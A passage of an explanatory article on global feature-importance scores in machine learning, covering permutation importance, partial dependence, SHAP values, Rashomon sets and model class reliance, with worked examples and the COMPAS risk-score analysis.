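# How global feature-importance scores can change while a model's accuracy stays the same

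## What importance scores measure and what accuracy leaves open

Global feature-importance methods give each input of a trained machine-learning model one score that summarizes how much the model relies on that input across a whole dataset. Analysts use these scores to see what drives a model that is too complicated to read directly. The statistician Leo Breiman introduced one of the best-known methods in 2001 for random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. In *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018) write that these tools can help identify inputs that need precise measurement, make a "black box" more transparent, and work out when a model may fail.

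Two models can predict equally well and rank their inputs in opposite orders, so good predictions are not enough reason to trust an importance report. Even for a single model, the scores can change depending on which rows an analyst uses to compute them or how the inputs are coded.

### Accuracy and explanation

A trained model is a function f that takes the inputs x for one case, such as an applicant's income and age, and returns a prediction f(x). A training algorithm selects this function from a class of candidates, such as all linear formulas, by fitting it to a set of examples. A loss function L measures the error on one case. Under squared error, L = (y − f(x))², where y is the true value. Because a model can do well on its training examples by memorising them, developers set some examples aside and use the average loss on those to measure the model's held-out accuracy.

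D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, treat this test as a guarantee about average performance on future data from the same source. It guarantees nothing about how the model arrives at its predictions. They call a training procedure underspecified when it could return many different models with similar held-out error, and compare this to a system of linear equations that has many solutions because it has more unknowns than equations.

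An explanation may concern one prediction or the model as a whole. A rejected loan applicant who wants to know which of their details counted against them needs a local explanation. An auditor who wants to know what the lender's model relies on across all applicants needs a global one. The two can differ a lot, because an input that decides a few cases may barely affect an average over thousands.

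### Four measures on one small table

Suppose a courier adds a surcharge for express delivery, another for heavy parcels, and a third for parcels that are both. A model has learned these surcharges exactly: f = 4·express + 2·heavy + 4·express·heavy, where f is the total surcharge in pounds and each input is 1 for yes and 0 for no. The dataset contains four parcels.

| Parcel | Express | Heavy | Surcharge (y) | Prediction |
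|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 |

Permutation importance is the rise in error after an analyst shuffles one input's values among the rows. With x̃ᵢ for row i after the shuffle of input j, the formula is

PIⱼ = (1/n) Σᵢ [ L(yᵢ, f(x̃ᵢ)) − L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ)) ]

Reversing the express column makes A and C express parcels and B and D standard ones. The model then predicts 4, 0, 10 and 2, and the squared errors are 16, 16, 64 and 64, with a mean of 40. Most other shuffles change fewer rows, and the mean squared error averaged over all possible shuffles is 20. The same calculation for the heavy column gives 10. Fisher and colleagues leave out the pairings in which a row gets its own value back. This multiplies both scores by n/(n − 1), which is 4/3 here and close to 1 in a large dataset. They also prefer to divide the shuffled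 error by the original error rather than subtract, but the ratio is undefined when the original error is zero.

Partial dependence is the average prediction when one input takes the same value v in every row:

PDⱼ(v) = (1/n) Σᵢ f(xᵢ with input j set to v)

If all four parcels go by standard delivery, the predictions are 0, 0, 2 and 2, an average of 1. If all go express, they are 4, 4, 10 and 10, an average of 7. For weight, the average rises from 2 to 6. These averages give a partial dependence curve for each input, and some analysts use the curve's standard deviation as a score, which is 3 for express and 2 for weight. A model can use an input even if its curve is flat. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, give the example f = x₁x₂ with independent inputs and x₂ averaging zero. The partial dependence on x₁ is then zero everywhere, because the positive and negative effects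 cancel.

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among the players. In a model the inputs are the players, and v(S) is the average prediction when only the inputs in the set S keep their actual values. Input j receives

φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (p − |S| − 1)! / p! ] · [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

where p is the number of inputs and the sum runs over every set S that leaves j out. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) gives an equivalent recipe that is easier to picture: reveal the inputs one at a time in random order, record how far v moves when j appears, and average over all orders. The name SHAP value for an input's share of one prediction comes from *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017).

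The model f cannot run with missing inputs, so analysts usually fill in the inputs outside S with values from a background sample of rows. For parcel D, with all four parcels as background, the average prediction is 4 with nothing revealed, 7 with express revealed, 6 with weight revealed and 10 with both. Express adds 3 if it comes first (7 − 4) and 4 if it comes last (10 − 6), so its SHAP value is the average of the two, 3.5. Weight adds 2 if it comes first and 3 if it comes last, so its SHAP value is 2.5. The two values sum to 6, the difference between this parcel's prediction and the average prediction.

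| Parcel | Prediction minus average | SHAP value, express | SHAP value, heavy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −4 | −2.5 | −1.5 |
| B | 0 | 2.5 | −2.5 |
| C | −2 | −3.5 | 1.5 |
| D | 6 | 3.5 | 2.5 |

Global SHAP importance is the average absolute SHAP value, (1/n) Σᵢ |φⱼ(xᵢ)|, which is 3 for express and 2 for weight. Without the absolute value, both columns would average to zero.

So express leads on both scores, by 2 to 1 in permutation importance and by 3 to 2 in global SHAP importance. Permutation importance squares the errors, which gives more weight to large misses. It also compares predictions with true values, while SHAP values use only the predictions and would stay the same if every surcharge in the table were wrong.

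### Two identical inputs

The parcel table contains every combination of its inputs. Real data seldom do, and a very small example shows what follows from that. Let X₁ and X₂ be standardised inputs, with mean 0 and variance 1, that are identical in every row, like one temperature logged by two sensors. Let the target Y equal X₁. Now take the models

fₐ = aX₁ + (1 − a)X₂

for any number a. In a row where both inputs equal x, the prediction is ax + (1 − a)x = x, which is correct. Every one of these models has zero error on the training data, on held-out data and on all further data from the same source.

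Shuffling X₁ gives each row a value X₁′ from an unrelated row, so the prediction becomes aX₁′ + (1 − a)X₁ and the error is a(X₁ − X₁′). The squared difference between two independent draws with variance 1 averages 2, so the permutation importance of X₁ is 2a². The same steps give 2(1 − a)² for X₂. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, prove more generally that in linear models that minimise squared error, an input's expected importance per row is twice its squared coefficient times its variance.

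| a | Model | Error | Importance of X₁ | Importance of X₂ | Partial dependence slopes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | X₂ | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 and 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5X₁ + 0.5X₂ | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| 1 | X₁ | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 and 0 |
| 3 | 3X₁ − 2X₂ | 0 | 18 | 8 | 3 and −2 |

Either input can rank first, the two can tie, or both can score far above any score in the other rows. Global SHAP importance varies in the same way. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) shows that, for a linear model, the SHAP value computed with background rows is the coefficient times the input's distance from its mean. The two global scores are therefore in the ratio |a| to |1 − a|. In the row for a = 3, partial dependence on X₂ slopes downward, although the target always rises with X₂ in the data.

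Perfect copies are rare, but near copies have almost the same effect. Let X₂ be X₁ plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. Both importance formulas still hold exactly, and the error of fₐ is 0.01(1 − a)². Every model with a between 0 and 2 then explains at least 99% of the variance in Y, while the score of X₁ ranges from 0 to 8.

*A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) reports the effect in a model trained in the ordinary way. The data had 10,000 simulated rows and five inputs, two of which, X₁ and its near copy X₂, were unrelated to the target. A linear model with pairwise interactions explained 99.66% of the variance in the test data. It contained the term 0.36x₁ − 0.36x₂, which is close to zero on real rows. Shuffling broke the link between the two inputs, and permutation importance flagged both as relevant.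 By the rule above, this term alone adds about 0.26 to the squared error when X₁ is shuffled, about 25 times the model's test error of 0.0103. The paper reports no such result for a random forest that explained 99.37% of the variance in the same test data.

Accuracy constrains a model only where there are data. In the two-sensor example, all the data lie on the line x₁ = x₂, and the models agree there. At x₁ = 2, x₂ = −1, which is off that line, the prediction is −1 for a = 0, 0.5 for a = 0.5, 2 for a = 1 and 8 for a = 3. Shuffling a column produces rows like this one, as does setting an input to a fixed value or filling in absent inputs from a background sample. The scores are therefore averages that include the model's extrapolation, meaning its predictions for combinations of inputs that do not occur in the data. *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (2026) states formally that consistency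 of the loss on real data does not automatically extend to permuted rows, so permutation importance needs an additional assumption about the combinations that the data cover.

Whether this is a defect depends on what the analyst wants to know. If one sensor fails, x₁ and x₂ will differ, and the model with a = 3 will triple any error in the first sensor's reading. An engineer would want to know this before a sensor fails. König, Molnar and colleagues (2020) similarly argue in *Relative Feature Importance* that evaluating a model beyond its data gives more insight into its mechanism, which is desirable for purposes like safety.

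An analyst can instead use conditional importance, which replaces X₁ only with values that are plausible given X₂. Here the only plausible value is X₁ itself, so both inputs score zero for every a. Conditional SHAP values, which fill in absent inputs by the same principle, give each input exactly half the credit for every a. These scores no longer vary arbitrarily, but they also don't show which sensor the model depends on.

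### Three questions for one score

People use importance scores to answer at least three different questions: what this model uses, what any good model must use, and what matters in the world. *Regional Explanations* (2026) notes that variable importance has no ground truth because it has several definitions. Much of the apparent disagreement between scores comes from these differences in definition.

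The large differences in the two-sensor table are correct as a description of what each model uses, because the models have different coefficients. Chen and colleagues tested how well SHAP values describe what a model uses, with loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender. They trained a model to predict default, ranked each applicant's inputs by SHAP value, and then set up to ten of them to the average, one after another, while tracking the predicted risk. The predicted risk fell much further with rankings from marginal SHAP values, which are computed by filling in absent inputs without regard to the known ones, than with rankings from conditional SHAP values. Conditional values spread credit to correlated inputs that the model may not use. In a mortality model trained on US health survey data without body mass index, they still gave body mass index some importance.

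An analyst cannot tell from a single model's importance score which inputs any good model must use. In the two-sensor example, neither input is necessary, since f₀ does not use X₁ and f₁ does not use X₂. The analyst has to compare models, either by retraining without the input or by finding its lowest and highest importance across the Rashomon set. Fisher and colleagues use this term for all models of a given class whose error is within a stated tolerance of a reference model's. In *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) similarly distinguish between the predictive power that a given model gets from its inputs and the power that the best possible model could get.

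Importance scores based on retraining can also mislead. Raskutti and colleagues simulated data with pairs of nearly identical inputs, both of which were in the true formula. When they left out one input at a time, the paired inputs scored about as low as pure noise, because each could stand in for the other. It would have been a serious mistake to conclude from these scores that both inputs in a pair could be dropped together.

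Learning which variables affect the outcome is harder still. Let X₁ be the temperature of a room, X₂ the reading of a thermometer in it, and Y the speed at which a block of ice melts. Warming the room melts the ice faster, but warming the thermometer with a thumb does not, even though f₀ relies entirely on the thermometer and predicts perfectly. A variable that does affect the outcome can also seem unimportant. Raskutti and colleagues point out that in a chain where X affects M and M affects Y, X adds nothing to a prediction that already includes M, although changing X would change Y.

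Many researchers would settle for knowing that an input is associated with the target, but a non-zero score doesn't always show even that. Ewald and colleagues prove that a non-zero permutation importance shows an association only if the input is independent of the other inputs once the target is known. A non-zero conditional importance needs no such condition, but it shows instead that the input carries information about the target that the other inputs lack. Spreading credit across correlated inputs can help with discovery. Chen and colleagues took gene-expression data from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to pick only some inputs from a correlated group. Conditional SHAP values, which had done worse on the loans, recovered more of the 40 genes than the other kind did.

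### Four things that can change while accuracy holds

In practice, an importance report can change because of the model, the random seed, the coding of the inputs or the evaluation data. Varying a shows the effect of changing the model. The random seed can determine a if training starts from random coefficients w₁ and w₂ and uses gradient descent with small steps to reduce the squared error. Because the two columns are identical, every step changes both coefficients by the same amount, so their initial difference stays the same. Training ends at a = (1 + w₁ − w₂)/2, and the input that started with the larger coefficient still has the larger one.

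Importance scores depend on how the inputs are coded, even when the model's predictions stay the same for every possible pair of readings. We can replace the two sensor readings with their average M and their difference D = X₁ − X₂. The formula becomes fₐ = M + (a − ½)D, which gives the same predictions as before. But D is zero in every row of the data, so shuffling it doesn't change the predictions. The importance scores are now 2 for M and 0 for D, whatever the value of a.

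In the courier example, changing the evaluation data can reverse the order of the importance scores while the price list stays the same and the predictions stay perfect. If nine in ten parcels go express, and half of the parcels in both the express and non-express groups are heavy, the express column varies so little that shuffling it seldom changes a row. The surcharge for a heavy parcel is now £6 in most cases. The permutation importance of express falls from 20 to 7.2, and that of weight rises from 10 to 16.4.

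## Criminal risk scores: importance across equally accurate models

Courts in the United States use software that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend. One such program is COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions). Its developer, Northpointe, now part of Equivant, keeps the formula secret. COMPAS does not take race as an input, but other inputs may act as proxies for it.

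Researchers cannot inspect the COMPAS formula, but a public dataset lists COMPAS scores and criminal records for defendants in Broward County, Florida. They can train a model to reproduce the scores and measure how much that model relies on race. But another model might reproduce the scores equally well and rely on race much more, or not at all. Fisher and colleagues therefore looked for the lowest and highest reliance on race among all the models in a large class that reproduced the scores well.

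### Model reliance and its range

For a single model f, they use the ratio form of permutation importance, which they call model reliance:

MR(f) = e_shuffled(f) / e_original(f)

An analyst can shuffle one input or a group of inputs together. An importance score of 1 means that shuffling doesn't change the error, and a score of 2 means that it doubles the error. Scores below 1 can occur when a model has learned a relationship with the wrong sign, but such a model usually predicts worse than one that ignores the input.

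For a model class F, a reference model f_ref and a tolerance ε, the Rashomon set is

R(ε) = { f in F : e_original(f) ≤ e_original(f_ref) + ε }

The name comes from Kurosawa's 1950 film *Rashomon*, in which four witnesses give different accounts of the same encounter. The analyst picks the reference model in advance, such as a flowchart a hospital already uses or a model trained on a separate part of the data.

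Model class reliance is the range from the lowest to the highest MR(f) in this set. If the upper end is low, no good model in the class relies heavily on the input, and analysts can drop it with little loss of accuracy. If the lower end is high, every good model in the class relies heavily on it.

### Two inputs with a correlation of 0.95

Let X₁ and X₂ have mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.95, and let Y be X₁ plus independent noise with variance 1. The class contains the models fₐ = aX₁ + (1 − a)X₂. The prediction error is (1 − a)(X₁ − X₂) plus the noise, and X₁ − X₂ has variance 2 − 2(0.95) = 0.1, so

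e_original = 1 + 0.1(1 − a)²

The best model has a = 1 and an error of 1, all of it noise. If we accept errors up to 1.1, then (1 − a)² can be at most 1, so a can take any value from 0 to 2.

With X₁ shuffled, the error is

e_shuffled = 2 + a² + (1 − a)² − 1.9(1 − a)

At a = 2 this is 8.9, and the reliance on X₁ is 8.9/1.1, or about 8.1.

| a | Error | Reliance on X₁ | Reliance on X₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
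| 0 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 2.7 |
| 0.5 | 1.025 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| 1.5 | 1.025 | 5.3 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1.1 | 8.1 | 2.7 |

The model class reliance of X₁ therefore ranges from 1 to 8.1, although every model in the set explains between 45% and 50% of the variance in Y. An analyst who trained only the best model would report a reliance of 3 and have no sign that other values were possible.

Much of this width comes from information the two inputs share. Fisher and colleagues also define a version of the ratio for conditional importance, which they expect to give ranges closer to 1. If the inputs here are jointly normal, the conditional range is 1 to 1.35.

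### Computing the range

In this example we can try values of a, but a flexible model may have hundreds of coefficients, so Fisher and colleagues use a geometric argument. They plot each model as a point, with its original error e on the horizontal axis and its shuffled error s on the vertical axis. The model's reliance is the slope of the line from the origin to that point.

To bound the lower end, their algorithm picks a weight γ and finds h, the smallest value of γe + s in the whole class. No model can then have s below h − γe. If h is not negative, any model with an error of at most E must satisfy

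s/e ≥ h/e − γ ≥ h/E − γ

A binary search over γ finds the tightest bound of this kind. The upper end works the same way, with e + γs and a negative γ.

The difficulty of finding a feature's lowest and highest importance among equally accurate models depends on the model class. For linear models, each step of the search is a quadratic minimisation, which computers solve easily, while the paper leaves neural networks as an open problem. *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models* (2023) covers models that add up one step-shaped curve per input, and measures an input's importance by the average absolute height of its curve. For these models, a linear program can find the lowest importance but not the highest.

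### The ranges for COMPAS

The COMPAS analysis covers 3,373 defendants listed in the records as African-American or Caucasian, because the other groups were too small. The target is the COMPAS score for violent reoffending, so "error" here means failure to reproduce that score, not failure to predict crime. Fisher and colleagues call age, number of prior offences and whether the current charge is a felony "admissible" variables, and race and sex "inadmissible" ones. They did not mean these labels as legal categories.

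They used 500 defendants to set up the model class and trained the reference model on them. Each model in the class predicts a score from a person's similarity to those 500 people:

f(x) = μ + Σᵢ αᵢ exp(−‖x − dᵢ‖² / 2σ)

Here μ is the average score, dᵢ contains the i-th person's inputs, and the weights αᵢ differ from model to model. A cap on the overall size of the function limits overfitting. The tolerance was 10% of the cross-validated error. Reliance was measured on the other 2,873 defendants.

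| | Race and sex | Age, priors and felony charge |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance of the reference model | 1.09 | 2.78 |
| Error when retrained without the group, divided by error with it | 0.94 | 1.87 |
| Model class reliance | 1.00 to 1.56 | 1.77 to 3.61 |
| 95% bootstrap interval for the range | 1.00 to 1.73 | 1.62 to 3.96 |

The 1.09 describes only one imitation of COMPAS, so it doesn't support any conclusion about COMPAS itself. The 0.94 means that error fell by 6% when the algorithm ran without race and sex, so an accurate imitation doesn't need them, although COMPAS itself may still use them.

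The lower end of the range, 1.00, means that some model in the class reproduces the scores within the tolerance and gains nothing from race or sex, so the scores alone cannot prove that COMPAS uses either. The upper end, 1.56, is more useful because it means that no model in the class that stays within the tolerance has its error rise by more than 56% when race and sex are scrambled.

Applying this result to COMPAS requires assuming that the class contains a good model that relies on race and sex as much as COMPAS relies on them or on proxies missing from the data. If that assumption holds, COMPAS's reliance is at most 1.56, or 1.73 after allowing for sampling error.

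For the admissible group, the lower limit of 1.77 means that every good imitation in the class depends substantially on age, priors and the charge. Under the same kind of assumption, so does COMPAS. The paper also uses 1.77 as the lower limit when it allows for sampling error, but 1.77 is the point estimate, and the bootstrap interval supports a limit of only 1.62.

The 3.61 is the highest reliance of any model in the class, accurate or not, because the cap on the size of the functions rules out anything higher. The paper acknowledges that COMPAS may rely on the admissible inputs more than this.

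Since 1.77 is above 1.56, every good model in the class relies more on the admissible group than on race and sex. The bootstrap intervals overlap slightly, so this ordering is less certain than the point estimates suggest. Fisher and colleagues conclude that race and sex play anywhere from no role to a modest one in the score.

I̶n̶ practice two things weaken that conclusion.

The assumption cannot hold literally, because COMPAS reproduces its own scores without error and its reliance ratio would therefore have zero in the denominator. The range can instead be read as bounding the reliance of the best possible prediction of the score from the five recorded inputs, which is the quantity the paper's simulations target. The admissible inputs can also carry information about race. The paper points out that arrest rates differ between racial groups for reasons other than offending, and that the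 number of priors reflects this. Race could therefore influence the score through the criminal record even if reliance on the race column is low.

### The choice of class and tolerance

Unlike a single score, a range can rule out heavy reliance on a feature in models that nobody has trained. How much it rules out depends on two choices the analyst makes.

The range of reliance on X₁ depends on the tolerance and on which models are allowed, and the data don't determine either choice. In the example with a correlation of 0.95, cutting the tolerance from 0.1 to 0.01 narrows the admissible values of *a* to between 0.68 and 1.32, and the reliance on X₁ then runs from 1.9 to 4.4. Every good model now needs X₁, whereas a good model could ignore it at the looser tolerance. If the tolerance stays at 0.1 but models with negative weights are excluded, *a* can't exceed 1, and the upper end of the range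 falls from 8.1 to 3.

A model class can also be too simple to capture the true relationship. Fisher and colleagues simulated outcomes with increasing curvature and fitted only straight-line models. Bootstrap intervals for the range covered the true reliance at the intended 95% rate up to moderate curvature. Ordinary intervals, based on one model per resample, had begun to fail by that point. With more curvature, both methods failed. Larger samples generally made the errors worse because the intervals narrowed around a biased value. The intervals for the range were more robust than the ordinary ones, but typically two to four times as wide.

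A range describes models that someone could have built. A bank that wants to know how much its own credit model relies on age should measure that model directly. It can use the range to find out whether there is an equally good model that relies less on age.

### Trade-offs between inputs

Separate ranges don't show how a model's reliance on one input depends on its reliance on another. In the table above, reliance ranges from 1 to 8.1 for X₁ and from 1 to 2.7 for X₂. No good model ignores both inputs, even though each range includes 1 (no reliance), because a good model that ignores X₁ has a reliance of 2.7 on X₂.

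In *Variable Importance Clouds*, Dong and Rudin (2019) represent each good model as a point whose coordinates are its reliance on each input, and call the set of these points a variable importance cloud. They applied this method to data on 7,214 defendants in Broward County, using six yes-or-no inputs to predict whether each person would reoffend within two years.

Among good logistic regression models, reliance on prior record reached about 1.13. Reliance on race reached about 1.05, but some good models did not rely on race at all. The models that relied most on race had a reliance of only 1.025 to 1.075 on prior record, and those that relied most on prior record relied less on race. Decision trees showed a similar trade-off.

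Dong and Rudin use this to criticise the news organisation ProPublica. By their account, ProPublica fitted a linear model of COMPAS scores that depended on race and inferred that COMPAS depended on race or its proxies. The objection is sound, because another model might fit the scores equally well without using race. But the models in their own experiment predict reoffending, not COMPAS scores, so they do not show that such a model exists. The lower end of 1.00 in the COMPAS analysis comes closer to showing this.

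A cloud can also help with choosing a model. In a survey about coupons for coffee shops, Dong and Rudin doubted the answers about whether a driver had somewhere urgent to be. They found a model that reduced reliance on this input from 1.10 to 1.06, but its loss was 3% higher. Every good model relied on whether the person ever drank coffee, with reliance between 1.19 and 1.31.

### Ranges that change with the sample

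The Rashomon set is estimated from data, and the estimate can be poor. In *The Rashomon Importance Distribution*, Donnelly, Rudin and colleagues (2023) drew 500 bootstrap resamples (random draws with replacement) from a simulated dataset of 124 rows. The number of good decision trees varied from ten to over ten thousand across resamples. They measured importance as a difference, so 0 means no reliance. In one resample, one input's importance ranged from −0.1 to 0.33, which suggests that a good model can do without it. In another, the same input's importance ranged from 0.33 to 0.36, which suggests that every good model needs it.

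Their remedy is to average over resamples. For each resample, they find the good models and compute the share of them in which input j has an importance of at most k. The Rashomon importance distribution is the average of that share:

RIDⱼ(k) = average over resamples of [ good models with importance ≤ k ] / [ all good models ]

The result is a full distribution instead of two end points. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) recommends this approach because conventional importance scores can change when an analyst swaps a single observation.

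In simulations with a known formula, intervals from one training set contained the true formula's importance in 95% of comparisons with new datasets. Each competing method missed completely on at least one input. The intervals were also more stable across 50 independent noisy datasets, with a median overlap of 0.69 (1 is perfect agreement), compared with less than 0.55 for model class reliance and variable importance clouds.

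The theory behind the method is weaker than these results may suggest. With enough resamples, the estimate converges to the average over all resamples of the observed data. To connect that average to the true process, Donnelly and colleagues assume that models with loss close to the true model's also have similar feature importance. They argue that this is realistic for linear and additive models. The assumption fails for the two identical sensors, where models with equal loss differ widely in importance.

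The same caution applies to their study of HIV. They trained sparse decision trees (trees with few branches) to distinguish cells with high viral activity from those with low activity, using 14,614 cells from two donors. A little-studied gene, LINC00486, had a 78.4% probability of positive importance, the highest of any input. They take this as strong evidence that good models need the gene. Yet in 96.2% of resamples, the gene's range of importance across good models included zero, so at least one good model gained nothing from it. Most good models use the gene, which is a reason to study it further, but few resamples support calling it necessary.

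### Keeping only the orderings that all good models share

Averaging models can also hide disagreement between them. In *Partial Order in Chaos*, Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021) trained five neural networks on 1,000 simulated rows in which two inputs, x₁ and x₂, played symmetrical roles. They computed SHAP values for one prediction where x₁ and x₂ were equal. The averaged model gave x₂ a value of 4.65 and x₁ a value of 3.90, although neither should rank higher. Four of the networks ranked x₂ higher, but the fifth, which had the second-lowest error, ranked x₁ higher.

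Laberge and colleagues keep the statement "input i matters more than input j" only if it holds in every good model. This produces a partial ranking, in which some pairs of inputs have no order. In their example, x₁ and x₂ are not ranked against each other, but both rank above x₃, which ranks above an irrelevant fourth input. The method works for additive models, kernel regression and random forests.

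The rule applies to global scores too. In the example with a correlation of 0.95, a tolerance of 0.1 leaves X₁ and X₂ unranked, because X₂ has the higher score at a = 0 and X₁ has the higher score at a = 1. With a tolerance of 0.01, X₁ has the higher score in every good model, so the ranking can order them. A partial ranking therefore still depends on the tolerance, but it does not rank features whose order differs between good models.

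### How many trees are enough

These methods need a way to list the good models, but with ten inputs and four levels of branching, the Rashomon set of decision trees can have more than 10¹² members. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (Arslan, van der Linden and colleagues, 2025) presents an algorithm that lists trees from best to worst, so an analyst can stop at any point. The algorithm ran up to a hundred times faster than the previous method.

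They used it to test how closely importance scores from a few trees match those from the best 10,000. They removed each input in turn, listed the best trees again and measured how much worse the best trees had become. They repeated this on 20 resamples of each of 29 datasets. To compare full rankings, they used Kendall's τ, the share of input pairs in the same order minus the share in opposite orders. A τ of 0.7 means that about 85% of pairs are in the same order.

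| Compared with the best 10,000 trees | Best tree only | Best 100 trees |
|---|---|---|
| Datasets with τ of at least 0.7 | 5 of 29 | 17 of 29 |
| Datasets with top-five overlap of at least 0.8 | 19 of 29 | 26 of 29 |

The overlap is the number of inputs on both lists divided by the number on either. Two lists of five that differ in one input score only 0.67, so 0.8 is a demanding standard. A single tree often identifies the leading inputs but seldom gets the full order right. A hundred trees do much better, although they still fell short on the full ranking for 12 datasets. The test compares a small set of trees with a larger one, so it measures whether the small set can replace the large one, not whether its rankings are correct. Random seeds are a separate source of instability because they change the model that a training run returns.

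### Inputs that nobody recorded

All of these summaries cover only models built from the available inputs. *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (Donnelly, Katta and colleagues, 2026) uses data from the credit-scoring company FICO to show how missing inputs can affect the results. When the share of a borrower's accounts that carry a balance was the only input, its importance for predicting default was clearly above zero. Once other inputs were added, the interval for its importance included zero. An external risk rating stayed important throughout.

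They solve this by widening the tolerance. Suppose the outcome depends on recorded inputs x and an unrecorded input u. Fixing u at one value gives a sub-model that uses only x. If the model class contains every sub-model, and the analyst can name a level of error that none of them exceeds on the observed data, then a Rashomon set with that threshold contains them all. A variable's importance in any sub-model then lies between its lowest and highest importance in the set. Further corrections allow for sampling error and for scores, such as permutation importance, that depend on the data as well as the model.

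Suppose the data for the courier's price list record weight but not delivery speed. The two sub-models are 2·heavy for standard parcels and 4 + 6·heavy for express ones, and each has a mean squared error of 20 on the four parcels. The best model that uses weight alone has an error of 10, so a narrow tolerance around it would exclude both. Raising the error threshold to 20 admits them, but it also admits formulas whose surcharges for heavy parcels range from about −£2.30 to £10.30, although the true surcharges are £2 and £6.

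In partly simulated tests, Donnelly and colleagues found their bounds tight enough to be useful. The analyst still has to set the threshold from outside knowledge, because they cannot tell from the recorded data how much an unrecorded input matters.

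## Correlated inputs: what shuffling does to the score

A driver's age limits how long they can have been driving. If an insurer's analyst shuffles the experience column, some rows will describe a 20-year-old with 30 years of driving experience. The model still returns predictions for these rows, but no such drivers exist, so neither training nor testing could show whether the predictions are sensible. Hooker and Mentch give a starker example, in which a model's inputs include sex and pregnancy, and shuffling the pregnancy column makes men as likely as women to be listed as pregnant. The importance score then depends partly on what the model predicts for these impossible cases.

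### A simulation with known coefficients

To see how far this distorts a ranking, Hooker and Mentch generated data from a formula they knew:

y = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅ + 0·x₆ + 0.5x₇ + 0.8x₈ + 1.2x₉ + 1.5x₁₀ + ε

The noise ε has a standard deviation of 0.1, and each input is uniform between 0 and 1. The inputs are independent except for x₁ and x₂, which a Gaussian copula links. This device correlates variables as if they came from a joint bell curve, while each keeps its own distribution. With the correlation set to 0 or 0.9, they drew 2,000 rows, trained a random forest, a neural network with 20 hidden units and a linear model, and ranked the inputs by permutation importance. They averaged the ranks over 50 repetitions. (Zhou joined them as an author for the 2021 journal version.)

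The first five inputs have equal coefficients, so their importance scores should tie. They did in all three models when there was no correlation. At a correlation of 0.9, the forest and the network ranked x₁ and x₂ above x₃, x₄ and x₅, and often above x₉, whose coefficient is 20% larger. The linear model kept the correct order.

They then lowered the coefficients of x₁ and x₂ to 0.8 and tried seven correlations between 0 and 0.9, with 100 to 5,000 rows. In small samples, even weak correlation raised x₁ and x₂ above the three inputs with larger coefficients. More data corrected this when the correlation was weak, but only partly when it was strong. Under strong correlation, the average rank of x₁ and x₂, counting from the least important input, never fell below 5, while the correct value is 4.

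The linear model ranks the inputs correctly because Hooker and Mentch's rule for linear models' scores does not include correlation. A uniform input has a variance of 1/12, so x₁ scores 2 × 1² × 1/12, or about 0.167, with or without a correlated partner. In the empty corners, the model extends the plane it fitted to the data, and the true function is also a plane. Linear models with interaction terms lack this protection. Ewald and colleagues' linear model had pairwise interaction terms and flagged two irrelevant inputs.

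Flexible models can predict almost anything for combinations of inputs that are rare in the training data. Hooker and Mentch show this with 200 rows in which y is x₁ plus noise, and x₂ is correlated with x₁ at 0.9 but has no effect on y. A decision tree divides the plane into rectangles and predicts the average target of the training rows in each one. Because the data lie along the diagonal, a rectangle that covers the corner with large x₁ and small x₂ has to extend far enough to include some training rows. It may include rows where both inputs are large, which gives a high prediction, or rows where both are small, which gives a low one. When many trees are averaged, the prediction in that corner changes with x₂, so shuffling x₂ raises the error. Neural networks have a different problem, which is that across 100 networks trained on such data, predictions varied much more between networks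 away from the diagonal than near it.

### A limit on how far partial dependence can move

We can work out how much freedom the missing rows leave. Take two models f and g whose predictions lie between 0 and 1, such as the probability of a claim, and which agree on every real row. For partial dependence at a value v, let s be the share of the n constructed rows that fall outside the data. On the rest, f and g agree. On the rows outside, they can differ by at most 1, so

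|PD_f(v) − PD_g(v)| ≤ (1/n) Σᵢ |f − g| ≤ (1/n)(sn · 1 + (1 − s)n · 0) = s

Suppose people can drive from the age of 17 and 30% of the insurer's customers are under 47. Setting experience to 30 years then makes 30% of the rows impossible, so s = 0.3. If the average prediction on the other 70% is 0.4, those rows contribute 0.28 to the partial dependence. The impossible rows can contribute anything from 0 to 0.3. The curve at 30 years can be anywhere between 0.28 and 0.58, and no accuracy test on real drivers can narrow that range.

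The situation may be quite different at one year of experience, because people of any age can be new drivers. If the data include new drivers of every age, s = 0 and the two models must have exactly the same partial dependence at one year. The data can therefore fix one end of a curve while leaving the other end close to arbitrary.

With continuous inputs, a constructed row seldom matches a real one exactly, so the analyst has to decide how close counts as a match. If the models differ by up to δ near the data, the limit becomes s + (1 − s)δ, or 0.314 for s = 0.3 and δ = 0.02. The same reasoning gives a limit on differences in permutation importance under squared error if the targets also lie between 0 and 1, with s as the share of shuffled rows outside the data. These limits are for the worst case, in which the two models disagree as much as possible. Ordinary training seldom produces such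 a pair, but someone who wants to disguise a model can aim for one.

### Shuffling among similar rows, or retraining

The most direct remedy is conditional permutation, which Strobl and colleagues proposed for random forests in 2008. The analyst finds the inputs that correlate strongly with input j, groups rows with similar values of those inputs, and shuffles input j only within each group. The score is the resulting rise in error. The insurer would shuffle driving experience only among drivers of similar age.

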